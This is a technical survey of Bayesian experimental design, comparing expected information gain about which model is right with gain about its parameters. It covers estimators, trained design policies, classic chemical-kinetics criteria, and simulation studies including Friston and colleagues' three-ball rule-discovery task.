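Estimating the total gain takes only one inner average, over models and parameters together. Yuh and colleagues estimate it this way, comparing each simulated result's probability under one equation and one parameter setting with its average probability over the alternatives. To divide the total into the two gains, the agent must also estimate p(y | m, a) for each model, which introduces another bias. On the first lamp trial, where the true gain over models is zero, 10 draws per model give an average estimate of about −0.009 nats. An exact gain can't be negative, so small estimated gains over models may be only sampling error.

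Computing the gains takes even more work if one action produces a whole dataset. In *Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification*, Hainy, Price and colleagues (2019) point out that the agent must then calculate every model's posterior probability for thousands of simulated datasets, even though doing this well for a single dataset is still a research problem. They instead simulate datasets from each model and train decision trees to predict which model produced each one. The best experiment is the one whose data lead to the fewest wrong predictions. This method only requires that the models can be simulated, and it needs far fewer simulations than earlier methods for models whose likelihoods can't be calculated.

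However, the error rate is a different score from the gain over models. When the newcomer is already 90% sure that the lamp is wired, a second use of the circuit tester has a gain of 0.211 bits. But "wired" remains at least as good a guess as "unwired" whichever report comes back, so the expected error rate stays at 10%. An agent that chose one test at a time by error rate would have no reason to use the tester again, even though two more reports could change its guess.

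### Bounds from an approximate posterior

Variational bounds avoid the inner simulation. The agent trains a function q(θ | y) that takes a result and returns an approximate posterior. It then uses the inequality

expected information gain ≥ H[p(θ)] + average over θ and y of log q(θ | y)

The two sides are equal if q is the true posterior. Otherwise, the bound is below the true gain by the average divergence of the true posterior from q. Training q to raise the bound therefore also brings q closer to the true posterior. With the circuit tester, the true posterior after a report gives that report's model a probability of 90%. If q gives it 80%, the bound is 0.478 bits, while the true gain is 0.531 bits.

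This is the Barber–Agakov bound. *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Dong and Huan, 2023) describes several other bounds, which replace the approximate posterior q with a "critic", a function trained to score how well a parameter value and a result go together. Both kinds of bound work when the agent can simulate a model but can't write down its likelihood. Early uses of the Barber–Agakov bound for experiments gave q a simple shape, such as a bell curve. Later ones use normalizing flows, which are neural networks that transform a simple distribution into a complicated one.

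If θ is the identity of the model, q is a classifier that returns probabilities, and the bound applies to the gain about models. So an agent can train one function for the models and another for each model's parameters. Shen and colleagues do this and give each gain its own weight between 0 and 1. When both weights are 1, the score is the total gain.

With a lower bound, the agent doesn't overestimate an action's gain on average, but it can still rank actions wrongly. If one experiment leads to a posterior with a simple shape and another to a posterior with several separate peaks, a simple approximate posterior q underestimates the gain from the second. Nested Monte Carlo overestimates the gain on average, so using both gives the agent a range that contains the true gain, apart from random error.

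### Policies trained in advance

All these methods require the agent to calculate between actions. A person answering an adaptive questionnaire won't wait minutes for each question, and a machine under test may need a new input within milliseconds. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021), by Foster and colleagues, moves this calculation to before the experiment by training a neural network, the policy, that takes the actions and results so far and returns the next action.

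The obvious training method would be to compute the best one-step choice in many simulated experiments and have the network copy it. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that this would mean running the expensive procedure over and over to produce the examples. Deep Adaptive Design instead uses the fact that the gains from successive actions add up to the gain of the whole series, and trains the network on that total:

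1. Draw a "true" parameter value θ_0 from the prior.
2. Let the network choose every action in a simulated experiment, with results generated from θ_0.
3. Draw L other parameter values from the prior for contrast.
4. Divide the probability of the whole record under θ_0 by its average probability under all L + 1 values, and take the logarithm.
5. Adjust the network to increase this score, and repeat with new draws.

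The average score is a lower bound on the total information gained. θ_0 is one of the values in the denominator, so the ratio can never exceed L + 1. With L = 1,000 contrasting values, the score can't go above 6.9 nats, even if the experiment yields much more information. Increasing L raises this limit but makes training take more computation. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) describes the trade as computationally heavy training in return for a single quick pass through the network at each choice, which is worthwhile over many uses.

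A network scored on the whole series can also learn to plan, taking an action that reveals nothing at first but makes later results informative. For example, the first trial of the switch doesn't reveal whether there is a wire, but it makes later trials informative about that. If each draw includes a model as well as its parameters, the same score is a bound on the total gain. Shen and colleagues' method also trains a policy, and it can target either gain separately. They report that it needs fewer simulations than earlier methods.

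In *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026) measured the accuracy and speed of a policy that chooses inputs to physical systems with known equations and unknown parameters. For a bioreactor, the policy's parameter estimates had about 30% less error than those from the best plan fixed in advance. For an electric motor, the policy chose each input in 24 microseconds, while calculating the choice afresh took 7.4 milliseconds, about 300 times as long.

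The original method needs the derivatives of the model's predictions, so that training can trace how a change in an action changes the results. Later versions use reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores. *Active Inference with People* (2026) warns that gradient-based training may also suit a discrete set of actions poorly, such as a bank of test questions, though newer work addresses this case. A network trained on simulations from the prior may also do badly when the real experiment turns out differently from most of them. *Step-DAD* (2025) addresses this by pausing during the experiment to infer the posterior and retrain the policy for the remaining steps, which makes it slower. Because a policy only chooses actions, the posterior has to be inferred separately, which is also slow. *JADAI* (2025) trains a second network alongside the policy to infer it.

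It is hard to say which of these methods is best. In *TestBED*, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the largest controlled comparison so far, and no method won on every task. Deep Adaptive Design improved substantially when they gave the network an explicit signal of the current step, which the original lacked. Policies trained with variational posteriors, which few earlier papers had included as a comparison, were highly competitive when given modern networks and similar computing time. On several popular tasks, a carefully tuned plan fixed in advance did surprisingly well, so those tasks are poor tests of the value of adapting. Some of the advantages that earlier papers credited to new methods may have come from implementation details.

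### When the gain over parameters disappears

Active inference agents usually plan without a pretrained policy. They can score every possible sequence of actions, but with four actions and eight steps there are already 65,536 sequences. Message passing needs less computation. The agent breaks the problem into small linked parts and passes beliefs between them until the beliefs are consistent. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, showed that a common simplification of this calculation removes the gain over parameters.

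The simplification is a mean-field factorisation. It writes the agent's joint belief about future observations y, states x and parameters θ as a product, q(y, x) × q(θ), which lets the agent keep its beliefs about parameters as simple Dirichlet counts. But the product also makes observations and parameters independent under the agent's own beliefs, so the expected information gain about parameters is exactly zero for every action. The expected gain about which of several known models applies can still be above zero, because the model variable may stay in the same factor as the observations.

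Waldeck's solution gives each step of the imagined future its own copy of the parameters. Every copy starts from the agent's current counts, and what happens at one step doesn't affect the copy at another. Within a step, the belief stays joint, so an imagined observation adds one count and shifts the belief about the parameters as it should. The message passing then uses the size of that shift as a weight that favours informative outcomes.

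This approximation doesn't reduce the expected gain after an imagined visit, so it overestimates the gain from repeated visits. With counts of (1,1), it gives two visits to the same place a gain of 2 × 0.193 = 0.386 nats, but the true total is 0.330 because the second visit provides less information. Waldeck's agent limits this error by planning again after each real step. Another approximation replaces a mixture of Dirichlet beliefs with a single Dirichlet, which slightly overstates the gain when counts are low.

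Waldeck tested the method in two small grid mazes. In the fog maze, the agent had to learn what it would observe in each cell. A short route led through cells that looked alike, and a longer one through cells it could tell apart. In the detour maze, the agent had to learn where its actions led. It could take a route that succeeded half the time or explore unmapped doors that led safely to the goal. The table gives the average number of episodes in which each planner reached the goal.

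| Planner | Fog maze, of 100 | Detour maze, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 95.8 | 300 |
| Preferences only, with the same learning rule | 81.4 | 146 |
| Full score without either gain over parameters | 0 | 300 |
| As above, and without the bonus for uncertain transitions | 0 | 146 |
| Random actions | 1.0 | 1.3 |

In the fog maze, the full planner reached the goal in every episode from about the thirtieth on. Without the gains, the agent still had a penalty for ambiguous observations but no reward for resolving the ambiguity. It treated every unvisited cell as maximally ambiguous, so it spent all its episodes bumping into the wall beside the start.

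The detour maze is weaker evidence for the gain over parameters, because the full score also contains a bonus for actions whose next state is uncertain. Either term alone was enough to send the agent through the doors, and with only the gain over parameters it succeeded 298 times. The agent gambled again only without both terms. A planner that scored every sequence of actions directly also took the detour in all 100 of its episodes, so the exploration came from the score rather than from message passing.

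The tests used five random seeds in one maze and three in the other. According to Waldeck, the advantage requires that the agent can survive exploring, that the unknown region is small enough for the agent to run out of things to learn, and that knowing the model changes the best route. Both mazes had a single known structure, so the gain over models did not affect the results.

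## When do learning the model and learning its parameters call for different actions?

The two gains conflict when the observation that best separates the models does little to narrow down their parameters, or the reverse. Statisticians met this problem in the 1960s while helping chemists who had several possible mechanisms for a reaction. The chemists wanted to know which mechanism was right and to estimate its rates well, but the best experiment for one purpose was often a poor choice for the other.

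### Box and Hill's criterion

Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, dealt only with the choice of mechanism and aimed to pick the experiment with the highest expected information gain about the model. Cochran (1972), in *Experiments for Non-Linear Functions*, describes one of their simulated examples, in which the candidates were reactions of first to fourth order. (A reaction's order is the power of the concentration to which its rate is proportional.) After four starting experiments, the second-order model had a probability of 43% and the third-order model 50%. Four more experiments, chosen by this criterion, raised the probability of the second-order model, the correct one, to almost 100%.

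Box and Hill did not compute the gain itself. It contains the logarithm of an average over the models, which leads to a difficult integral, so they replaced it with the average of the logarithms. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, set out the result:

D = sum over all pairs of models of p_i p_j × [KL(f_i ‖ f_j) + KL(f_j ‖ f_i)]

Here p_i is the current probability of model i, and f_i is its prediction, p(y | m_i, a). An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, and the gain subtracts this term, so D is never smaller than the true gain and can be much larger.

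For the circuit tester that is right 90% of the time, D is 1.268 bits. This is more than twice the true gain and more than the 1 bit there is to learn. Among the four tests, test C has an infinite D because a "no" is impossible under model 1. An agent that used D to tell the models apart would therefore choose C over A, although A has the higher gain over models.

With normally distributed errors no result is impossible, and D has a simple formula. For two models it is

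D = ½ p_1 p_2 × [(v_1 − v_2)² / (v_1 v_2) + (μ_1 − μ_2)² × (1/v_1 + 1/v_2)]

where μ_i is the result that model i predicts and v_i is the variance of that prediction. The variance includes measurement noise and the model's uncertainty about its own parameters. As Cochran notes, it is tempting to look for the experiment where the predictions are furthest apart, but their precision matters too. If the parameters are poorly known, a wide gap between predictions may mean little.

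D grows with the square of the gap, while the true gain levels off once the result is sure to identify the model. This does little harm with two models, but Meeter and colleagues warn that with three or more, D can favour experiments that yield a lot of information about models the data have nearly ruled out.

For example, suppose two models have a probability of 49.5% each and a third has 1%. In the first experiment, the third model's prediction differs from those of the other two by 20 standard deviations of the noise. In the second, the two leading models' predictions differ by 2 standard deviations, and the third model makes the same prediction as one of them. If the parameters are known, D is about 4 nats for the first experiment and 1 nat for the second. The true gains are 0.06 and about 0.34 nats, so choosing by D selects the less informative experiment.

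*Numerical Aspects of Uncertainty in the Design of Optimal Experiments* (Hoffmann, 2016) reports a large simulation study in which a popular approximation of the criterion was surprisingly inefficient, especially with three or more models. Simulations by Meeter and colleagues gave more favorable results. To find the one odd coin among three, Box and Hill's rule needed 140 tosses on average. A rule by Herman Chernoff, which acts as if the leading hypothesis were true, needed 201, or 115 after a small change. Meeter and colleagues thought Box and Hill's rule did well because it avoids committing to one hypothesis too early.

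### A weight that shifts from models to parameters

In 1968 Hill, William Hunter and Dean Wichern added parameter estimation to the criterion. Cochran gives their score as

Score = w × D/D_max + (1 − w) × sum over models of p_i × E_i/E_i,max

E_i measures how precisely the agent could estimate model i's parameters after the experiment. It is the determinant of the information matrix, and it is larger when the plausible parameter values fill a smaller region. Dividing D and each E_i by its highest value among the available experiments puts both parts on a scale from 0 to 1.

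The weight w depends on how far one model has pulled ahead. With K models, of which the leading one has probability p_best, one of their suggestions was

w = [K(1 − p_best)/(K − 1)]^λ

When all the models are equally probable, w is 1 and the agent only tries to tell them apart. As p_best approaches 1, w approaches 0 and the agent shifts to estimating parameters. The exponent λ sets how fast w falls. The table shows w for four models.

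| Probability of the leading model | w with λ = 1 | w with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Borth's total gain, proposed seven years later, has no such schedule. It adds the two gains, so a bit about the model always counts as much as a bit about a parameter. Its emphasis still shifts, because an agent that is nearly sure of the model has little left to learn about it. With two models, an experiment can reveal at most 0.081 bits about which is correct when one has a probability of 99%. Hill, Hunter and Wichern need an explicit weight because they divide by the maximum, so the best available experiment for telling models apart scores 1 even if it would reveal almost nothing about them.

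The two rules differ most at the start. Suppose an agent applies the 1968 schedule to the four tests, with λ = 1 and the exact gains in place of D and E. The two models are equally probable, so w is 1 and the agent runs test A. An agent using the total gain runs test C. Once test A has made one model 90% probable, w falls to 0.2 and both rules select the same next test, which is B if the report favoured model 1 and C if it favoured model 2.

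In *Design of Follow-Up Experiments for Improving Model Discrimination and Parameter Estimation*, Ng and Chick argue that simply adding the score for telling models apart to the score for estimating parameters can neglect one of the aims. In their 50 simulated experiments with a known model, the first score varied across the available designs by 7.42 on average and the second by only 0.59, so the first would have almost entirely determined the choice of design. They therefore divide each score by its range before adding them. With a moderate weight on each aim, the rescaled sum led to the true model in 49 of the 50 experiments.

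But the score that varied by 7.42 was D, which overstates the gain. Ng and Chick kept only models with a probability of at least 2%, so there were at most 50, and no experiment's true gain over models could exceed 3.9 nats. At least part of the imbalance therefore came from the approximation. Exact gains can also be unequal, but only because the available experiments can reveal more about one unknown than about the other. Someone who cares more about the unknown with the smaller gain has a reason to reweight the sum.

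Ng and Chick compared their score with Borth's exact one on data from a chemical reactor. After 12 runs, the leading model of 32,768 candidates had a probability of 5%. Three more runs raised this to 19% when chosen by the rescaled sum, 17% by the 1968 score and 13% by Borth's. This was a single dataset with three added runs, so luck may explain the order. The difference in computing time is clearer, since scoring every possible set of four added runs took 453 hours with Borth's criterion and under two hours with either of the others.

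### Predators and prey

Moffat and colleagues compared the three aims most directly, using simulated experiments on how many prey a predator eats. In each experiment, the agent chooses how many prey to provide, from 1 to 300, and counts how many the predator has eaten after 24 hours.

The four candidate models combined two types of predator response with two distributions for the number of prey eaten. In a "type II" response, the risk to each prey animal is highest when prey are scarce. In a "type III" response, the risk first rises with the number of prey. The number eaten could follow a binomial distribution, in which each animal's fate is independent, or a beta-binomial one, which is more variable. Every model has an attack rate and a handling time (how long the predator spends on each catch), and the beta-binomial models have a third parameter for the extra variability.

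The two aims can conflict in these models. When prey are abundant, type II and type III predators both eat at a rate limited by the handling time. An experiment with abundant prey can therefore give a precise estimate of the handling time but little information about the predator's type, which is easier to identify when prey are scarcer. However, an experiment with a single prey animal cannot distinguish the binomial model from the beta-binomial model if both give the animal the same chance of being eaten, because their predictions are then identical.

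For each of the four models, Moffat and colleagues took ten realistic parameter settings from a fit to real data, giving 40 true settings. They compared four ways to choose the number of prey: at random, by the gain over parameters, by the gain over models, and by the total gain. They ran 30 simulations of 25 experiments for each setting and method, or 4,800 simulations in all. The four models started with equal probabilities.

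Choosing actions by the gain over parameters gave the most precise estimates for the true model, and choosing by the gain over models was best at identifying it. Each method did poorly at the other task. The agent had trouble telling type II from type III when it chose by the gain over parameters or at random. Choosing by the total gain was only marginally worse on each task than the better of these two methods for that task.

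Under all three scores, most experiments used numbers of prey near the two ends of the range. The gain over parameters led to fewer experiments in the lowest third than the gain over models did. Under the gain over models, almost all experiments used small numbers of prey when the true model was beta-binomial, but many also used numbers near 300 when it was binomial. The choices under the total gain combined features of those under the other two scores.

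In a short illustrative run, Moffat and colleagues used the total gain to choose the number of prey in each of four experiments (299, 38, 20 and 30, in order). The probability of the true model rose from 25% to 45% and then 62%, but the last two results happened to lower it to 52% and then 47%. Four experiments were too few to identify the true model, although the estimate of the handling time became steadily more precise.

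McGree also found that using the total gain compromised little on either aim. In both studies, the agent's candidate set contained the true model. The good results may also depend on reasonable priors, since the total gain showed no consistent advantage when Sloman and colleagues tested it with wrong priors.

### A critical-care unit

Ng and Chick give a case in which choosing actions to learn only the parameters worked badly. They had a simulation of a hospital's critical-care facility and wanted to know which of 12 uncertain inputs, such as the arrival rate and the lengths of stay, affect how many patients the facility turns away. Each subset of the inputs is a model, so there are 4,096 models.

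After 64 simulation runs, the leading model had a probability of 43%. The model that an earlier study had identified from 128 runs ranked fifth, at 3%. Ng and Chick then used several methods to choose 32 more runs. The table shows the results for the earlier study's model. The last column is the determinant of the covariance matrix of that model's parameters, so a lower number means more precise estimates.

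| How they chose the 32 runs | Rank of the model | Its probability | Parameter variance (× 10⁻²⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling models apart only | 1st | 44% | 5.71 |
| Rescaled sum, w = 0.55 | 1st | 41% | 4.69 |
| 1968 score | 1st | 36% | 5.70 |
| Estimating parameters only | 4th | not given | 4.63 |

The rescaled sum came close to the best result in both columns. The runs chosen for estimation gave slightly more precise parameter estimates, but the same two models remained the most probable. Because the gain over parameters weights each model by its probability, it favours experiments that refine the parameters of the most probable models. If those models are wrong, the agent uses its runs to estimate parameters of the wrong models. This evidence is limited because Ng and Chick made only one set of runs for each method and took the answer from a longer study as correct.

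### Which to learn first

The critical-care case supports learning the model first and the parameters later, the order that Hill, Hunter and Wichern built into their weights. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) suggests the reverse, designing the first round to estimate the parameters and later rounds to tell models apart, because telling models apart assumes that the parameters are better known. *Experimental design for the joint model discrimination and precise parameter estimation* (Alberton, Schwaab and colleagues, 2011) cites a study by Donckels and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion for cases where the parameters are very uncertain at the start.

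Part of the disagreement comes from the methods used to tell models apart. Many criteria compare the models' predictions at the current best parameter estimates. If those estimates are far off, an experiment that seems to separate the models may not. The exact expected information gain about models averages over the plausible parameter values, so it is low for an experiment whose result the agent could not interpret without knowing the parameters better.

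That protects the agent from a bad experiment, but the one-step expected information gain about models is still zero for an experiment that only makes later experiments easier to interpret.

### Two tests that work only together

Suppose the newcomer finds a circuit tester that is always right. One of its two lights, red or green, means "wired", but the label has worn off. Which colour means "wired" is a parameter, r, with two equally likely values. The newcomer can try the tester on a circuit they know is wired, which reveals r. Or they can try it on the hall switch, which reveals how r and the right model are related. A red light there means either that red stands for "wired" and the lamp is wired, or that green stands for "wired" and the lamp is not.

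There is also a cheap, clearly labelled tester that is right 60% of the time and makes independent errors. The two models start with a probability of 50% each. Information gains are in bits.

| Test | Gain over models | Gain over parameters | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled tester on the known circuit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlabelled tester on the hall switch | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheap tester on the hall switch | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 |

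Neither use of the unlabelled tester gives any information about the model by itself, but the two together show whether the lamp is wired. On the hall switch, red and green are equally likely whether or not the lamp is wired, so the newcomer has to know what the colours mean before the result is informative. That knowledge raises the gain over models from testing the hall switch from 0 to 1 bit.

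A one-step agent that counts only the expected information gain about models first picks the cheap tester, which scores 0.029 bits. It keeps picking that tester because the unlabelled one still scores zero after each report. It needs about 59 uses on average to become 99% sure of the model, whereas two uses of the unlabelled tester would have made it certain.

An agent that counts only the gain over parameters also gets stuck. It starts with the unlabelled tester, and after one use it knows r within each model. Every test then has zero gain over parameters, so the agent has no reason to run the remaining one. An agent that uses the total gain runs both tests and has its answer after two steps.

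The 1968 schedule does worse than the plain sum here. With exact gains and λ = 1, w stays above one half until one model has a probability of more than 75%, so the agent uses the cheap tester about eight times on average before it turns to the unlabelled one. Learning the parameters first helps in this situation because every good test of the model depends on a parameter the agent does not know.

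### When one-step choice is safe

An agent that planned two tests at a time would choose correctly, because over two steps the unlabelled tester has a gain over models of 1 bit and the cheap tester 0.057 bits. Moffat and colleagues acknowledge that looking only one experiment ahead is not optimal and suggest trying two. But no fixed number of steps is always enough. If the meaning of the colours depended on two hidden switches inside the tester, and the newcomer had to check each one separately, the first gain over models would come only at the third test.

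The total gain avoids this trap because it counts the gain from r immediately. Suppose that results depend only on the model, its parameters and independent noise. A test's expected total gain is then the uncertainty about its result minus the uncertainty due to noise. Running another test first leaves the noise unchanged and, on average, cannot increase the uncertainty about the result, so on average it cannot increase the expected total gain. It can increase the expected gain over models, as the jump from 0 to 1 bit shows.

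Mathematicians call this kind of diminishing return submodularity. It guarantees that if an agent has to fix a set of tests in advance, and builds the set by repeatedly adding the test that most increases the total gain, it obtains at least 63% of the total gain of the best set of that size. The guarantee does not cover the gain over models. If the newcomer could also take a series of measurements worth 1.5 bits each about some unrelated parameter, choosing by total gain would lead it to prefer all of them to the tests that identify the model.

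An agent that picks each test after seeing the previous results needs a stronger property, adaptive submodularity, which requires that a test's expected benefit never rises as results come in, whatever they are. Information gain can violate this requirement. With the 90% tester, for instance, the expected gain from another use is 0.211 bits after one report, but returns to 0.531 bits if a second report contradicts the first.

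Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, looked for a different score that does have the property. They started from generalized binary search, a one-step rule for picking the test that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. This rule is close to optimal when test results are always correct, but they showed that it can do very badly when results can be wrong. Their replacement links every two detailed hypotheses that belong to different models and weights each link by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. A test result breaks a link if it rules out either hypothesis. The agent picks the test with the highest expected total weight of broken links.

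In the newcomer's case there are four detailed hypotheses, one for each combination of model and r, and four links between the models. Trying the unlabelled tester on the known circuit breaks three of the links, although its expected information gain about the models is zero. Trying it on the hall switch then breaks the last one. A test can therefore score above zero for helping to identify the model later, even if it doesn't yet make any model more probable. Golovin and colleagues proved that an agent using this score to choose one step at a time has an expected cost within a bounded multiple of the lowest possible.

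*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) extends this work to noisy tests whose results remain related even when the target is known. The two uses of the unlabelled tester are related in this way, because anyone who knew the model could work out one result from the other. Chen and colleagues note that picking the test that most reduces uncertainty about the target often works poorly on such tests, and they prove a near-optimal bound for a one-step rule that uses a different score. Both groups applied their methods to experiments that distinguish between economic theories of how people make risky decisions, and Chen and colleagues report that theirs performed strongly.

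## What happened when an agent lost each kind of gain in turn?

Friston and colleagues tested what the gain over models adds by simulating an agent that had to discover the rule of a small game. They then removed the gains from its score, starting with the gain over models. The agent found the rule fastest with all three gains, but the gain over models made little difference on its own.

### Three balls and a hidden rule

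Each trial has three balls, on the left, in the centre and on the right. Each ball is randomly red, green or blue. The agent can look at only one ball at a time. It has five moves, and in each it can shift its gaze, name a colour, or both. Whenever it names a colour, it learns whether the answer was correct.

The centre ball determines where the answer is. If the centre ball is red, the correct colour is the left ball's colour. If it is blue, the correct colour is the right ball's colour. If it is green, the correct colour is green.

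At the start, the agent doesn't know the table that gives the probability of "correct" for each combination of ball colours, gaze and answer. It knows almost everything else. It doesn't have to work out from raw images that there are three balls, that their colours stay the same during a trial, or what each of its moves does.

In one trial, an agent that knew the rule looked at the centre ball first and saw red. It then looked left, saw red again, and answered "red" on its remaining moves. While answering, it also looked at the right ball, whose colour was still unknown but could not affect the answer.

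The ARC-AGI-3 challenge, which is to discover a rule with no prior information about it, largely inspired the work. But Friston and colleagues say their method addresses only a small part of the challenge.

The three-ball task dates from 2017. The agent in that version already chose actions that would teach it about the table, but it compared the rules in a separate, later step. The researchers likened this step to sleep, and the sudden improvement after it to an "aha" moment. In the 2026 version, the agent compares the rules while it plays and uses the comparison to choose its next move.

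### From 2^432 rules to 81

The table has 432 cells, because there are 27 combinations of ball colours, four directions of gaze (one of them a neutral starting point) and four responses (one of them no answer). If each cell can be correct or incorrect, there are 2^432 possible rules, or about 10^130. Friston and colleagues cut this number by assuming that a plausible rule has certain symmetries.

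| Assumption added | Rules left |
|---|---|
| Each cell is either always correct or always incorrect | 2^432 |
| For each set of ball colours, exactly one combination of gaze and response is correct | 2^108 |
| The correct answer is always the colour of one of the three balls | 3^27, about 7.6 trillion |
| The colour of a single ball determines which ball has the answer | 81 |

The third assumption relies on the balls and the answers sharing three colours. The fourth relies on there being as many colours as balls, so that each colour can point to a ball. The colour that does this could be that of any of the three balls, and there are 27 ways to assign a ball to each colour, which gives 81 rules, or 79 distinct ones by Friston and colleagues' count. Requiring each colour to point to a different ball would have reduced the number to 18, keeping the true rule but excluding simple ones such as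 "always the left ball".

These assumptions provide most of the information needed to find the rule. If all the rules are equally probable, identifying one out of 2^432 takes 432 bits, while identifying one out of 81 takes only 6.3. The agent therefore has to get less than 2% of the original total from its moves. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that every added symmetry raises the risk of excluding the true rule, although in their simulations the true rule was always in the set.

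### Committing to a rule

The agent starts with a single table of Dirichlet counts, each the average of the counts that the 81 rules would give. For example, if the three balls have different colours, a third of the rules make red the correct answer, so the cell for "red" starts with 1/3 of a count for correct and 2/3 for incorrect. After each result, the agent updates this table and uses Bayesian model reduction to calculate the probability of each rule.

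It commits to a rule when the log odds of the most probable one pass a threshold:

ln [p_best / (1 − p_best)] > 16

The odds compare the winning rule with all the other rules combined, and 16 nats is about 8.9 million to 1. The agent then replaces its blended table with the winning rule's table.

Its goals also change at that moment. Until then, it has no preference between correct and incorrect answers and chooses moves only for information. Afterwards, it prefers a correct answer to no feedback by 2 nats and prefers no feedback to an incorrect answer by 6 nats, and it plans two moves ahead.

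In the game that Friston and colleagues show in detail, the agent named a colour on almost every move and was often wrong until it committed to the true rule at trial 18. It made no mistakes after that. It got four correct answers in a trial when the centre ball was green, but only three when the ball was another colour, because it had to use a move to look at a second ball.

*Unveiling the Aha! moment* (Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck, 2026) also models insight as Bayesian model reduction, and reports similarly abrupt changes in behaviour and confidence in a card-sorting task. In the three-ball task, part of the change is built in, because the agent's preference for being correct takes effect only when it commits.

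### The 64 games

Friston and colleagues ran 64 games with randomly chosen balls. The agent found the rule in as few as nine trials, but some games took more than 40. They then removed gains from the score the agent used to choose actions and repeated the games with the same balls. If the agent never found the rule, or committed to a wrong one, they recorded a discovery time of 64 trials. A game's score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones.

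| Gains in the agent's score | Games without the true rule | Mean discovery time (trials) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, parameters and models | 1 | 19.4 | 150 |
| States and parameters | 3 | not given | not given |
| States only | not given | 28.5 | 89.2 |
| None | about half | not given | 51 |

They give the length of a game as 32 trials in some places and 64 in others. These scores must come from games of 64 trials, because an agent that knows the rule gets at most four correct answers per trial, so 32 trials would give at most 128 points.

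There is good evidence that the gains over models and parameters help when used together. The agent discovered the rule faster with both than with neither in 57 of the 64 games. The difference of 9.1 trials is also large for this task. The agent can't choose which balls appear, and some sets reveal little. For example, if all three balls are red, the answer is red under every rule. By a calculation from the task's setup, even a perfect reasoner that learned the correct colour in every trial would need about ten trials on average to eliminate every rival rule. The two gains therefore closed about half the gap between 28.5 trials and that minimum.

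The scores add little evidence, because the agent ignores reward until it commits, so finding the rule earlier leaves it more trials to collect points. The bottom row is also a weak comparison, because an agent without any gains or preferences has nothing to base its choices on before it commits. Friston and colleagues describe its behaviour as random.

### The separate effect of the gain over models

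In the December 2025 preprint, Friston and colleagues removed the gain over models on its own in just one game, the one they show in detail. Across the 64 games, they removed it only together with the gain over parameters. The published version added the missing comparison, in which the agent lost only the gain over models. Without that gain, the agent failed in two games it had otherwise solved within 30 trials. It did not solve the game in which it had committed to a wrong rule, with or without that gain.

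Two games are too few to rule out chance. If the gain over models made no difference and two games changed by chance, both changes would favour keeping it one time in four. The two failures alone would raise the mean discovery time by at least one trial, because each replaced a time of at most 30 trials with 64. The effect on the other games could have been positive or negative, and the missing mean is needed to tell which.

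The game shown in detail suggests when the gain over models might matter. With all three gains, the agent committed to a rule at trial 18. Without the gain over models, two rules were still plausible after 32 trials. With only the gain over states, two rules were equally plausible after 32 trials, and the agent had nearly committed to a wrong one at trial 15. Friston and colleagues conclude that the gain over parameters is enough to eliminate many implausible rules, and that the gain over models becomes important later, when a few plausible rules remain.

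They also report that with no gains at all, the log odds in this game were close to zero after 32 trials, which they take to mean that the leading rule was no more likely than the rest. But these odds compare the leading rule with all the other rules combined, so log odds of zero mean that it had a probability of about 50%, up from 1.2% at the start. Random behaviour had produced considerable evidence, though far less than the threshold required.

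No comparison removed the gain over parameters while keeping the gain over models, so it is unknown whether the gain over models alone could have been enough.

### What the blended table leaves out

Each rule links many cells of the table, but the blended counts treat the cells as independent. As with the two game buttons, the gain over parameters should therefore leave out what a result reveals about other cells, and a separate gain over models should add it back. The 81 rules are simple enough to check this argument by hand.

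Suppose the agent has seen all three balls, which are red, green and blue from left to right. A third of the rules make red correct, and every rule gives a definite answer. Answering "red" therefore has an exact gain over models of 0.918 bits, the entropy of a result with a one-in-three chance. The blended counts of 1/3 and 2/3 give a gain over parameters of only 0.42 bits.

If "red" is correct, 27 rules remain, and under all of them "green" and "blue" are wrong for these balls. "Red" would also be correct wherever the agent was looking, because none of the 81 rules depends on gaze. But the table has a separate cell for each answer and each direction of gaze, and the counts in the other cells have not changed. The gain over parameters is therefore still 0.42 bits for answering "green", and also for answering "red" again while looking elsewhere, although the agent would learn nothing about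 the rule from either.

In the next trial, the balls are green, red and blue from left to right. Of the 27 remaining rules, 15 make green correct, 6 make red correct and 6 make blue correct. The exact gain over models is 0.991 bits for "green" and 0.764 bits for each of the other answers. The gain over parameters is 0.42 bits for all three, so only the gain over models gives the agent a reason to prefer "green".

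The argument is therefore right that the blended table loses information that the gain over models can restore. But in the same example, nearly all the agent's uncertainty about the table is uncertainty about the rule, which is a problem for reading the comparisons as a test of two kinds of learning. Once the agent knows the rule, it has no numbers left to estimate, because each cell is either correct or incorrect. A gain over parameters computed within each rule would be zero, or 0.13 bits for a new cell if the rules used a small count of 1/32 in place of 0.

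Friston and colleagues' "gain over parameters" thus roughly measures progress towards finding the rule, and the gain over models measures the same progress. This may be why removing only the gain over models had so little effect. If the rules themselves had unknown probabilities, such as a button that wins 70% of the time, the two gains could be highest for different moves, and removing one might have a larger effect.

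The design of the game also limits how much a better choice of answer can help. There are only three colours and the agent has five moves, so an agent that tries whatever it has tried least can often find the correct colour by the end of a trial. After that, it has to wait for a set of balls on which the remaining rules disagree. If two rules differ only when the centre ball is blue, no choice of answer can tell them apart in a trial where that ball is red.

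### Averaging over results or updating on a prediction

Friston and colleagues define the gain over models as an average over possible results. But their next equation, which gives the probabilities needed to compute that gain, updates the rules using the predicted result instead. The same shortcut reduced a large gain to zero in the earlier example of a button that nearly always wins or nearly always loses.

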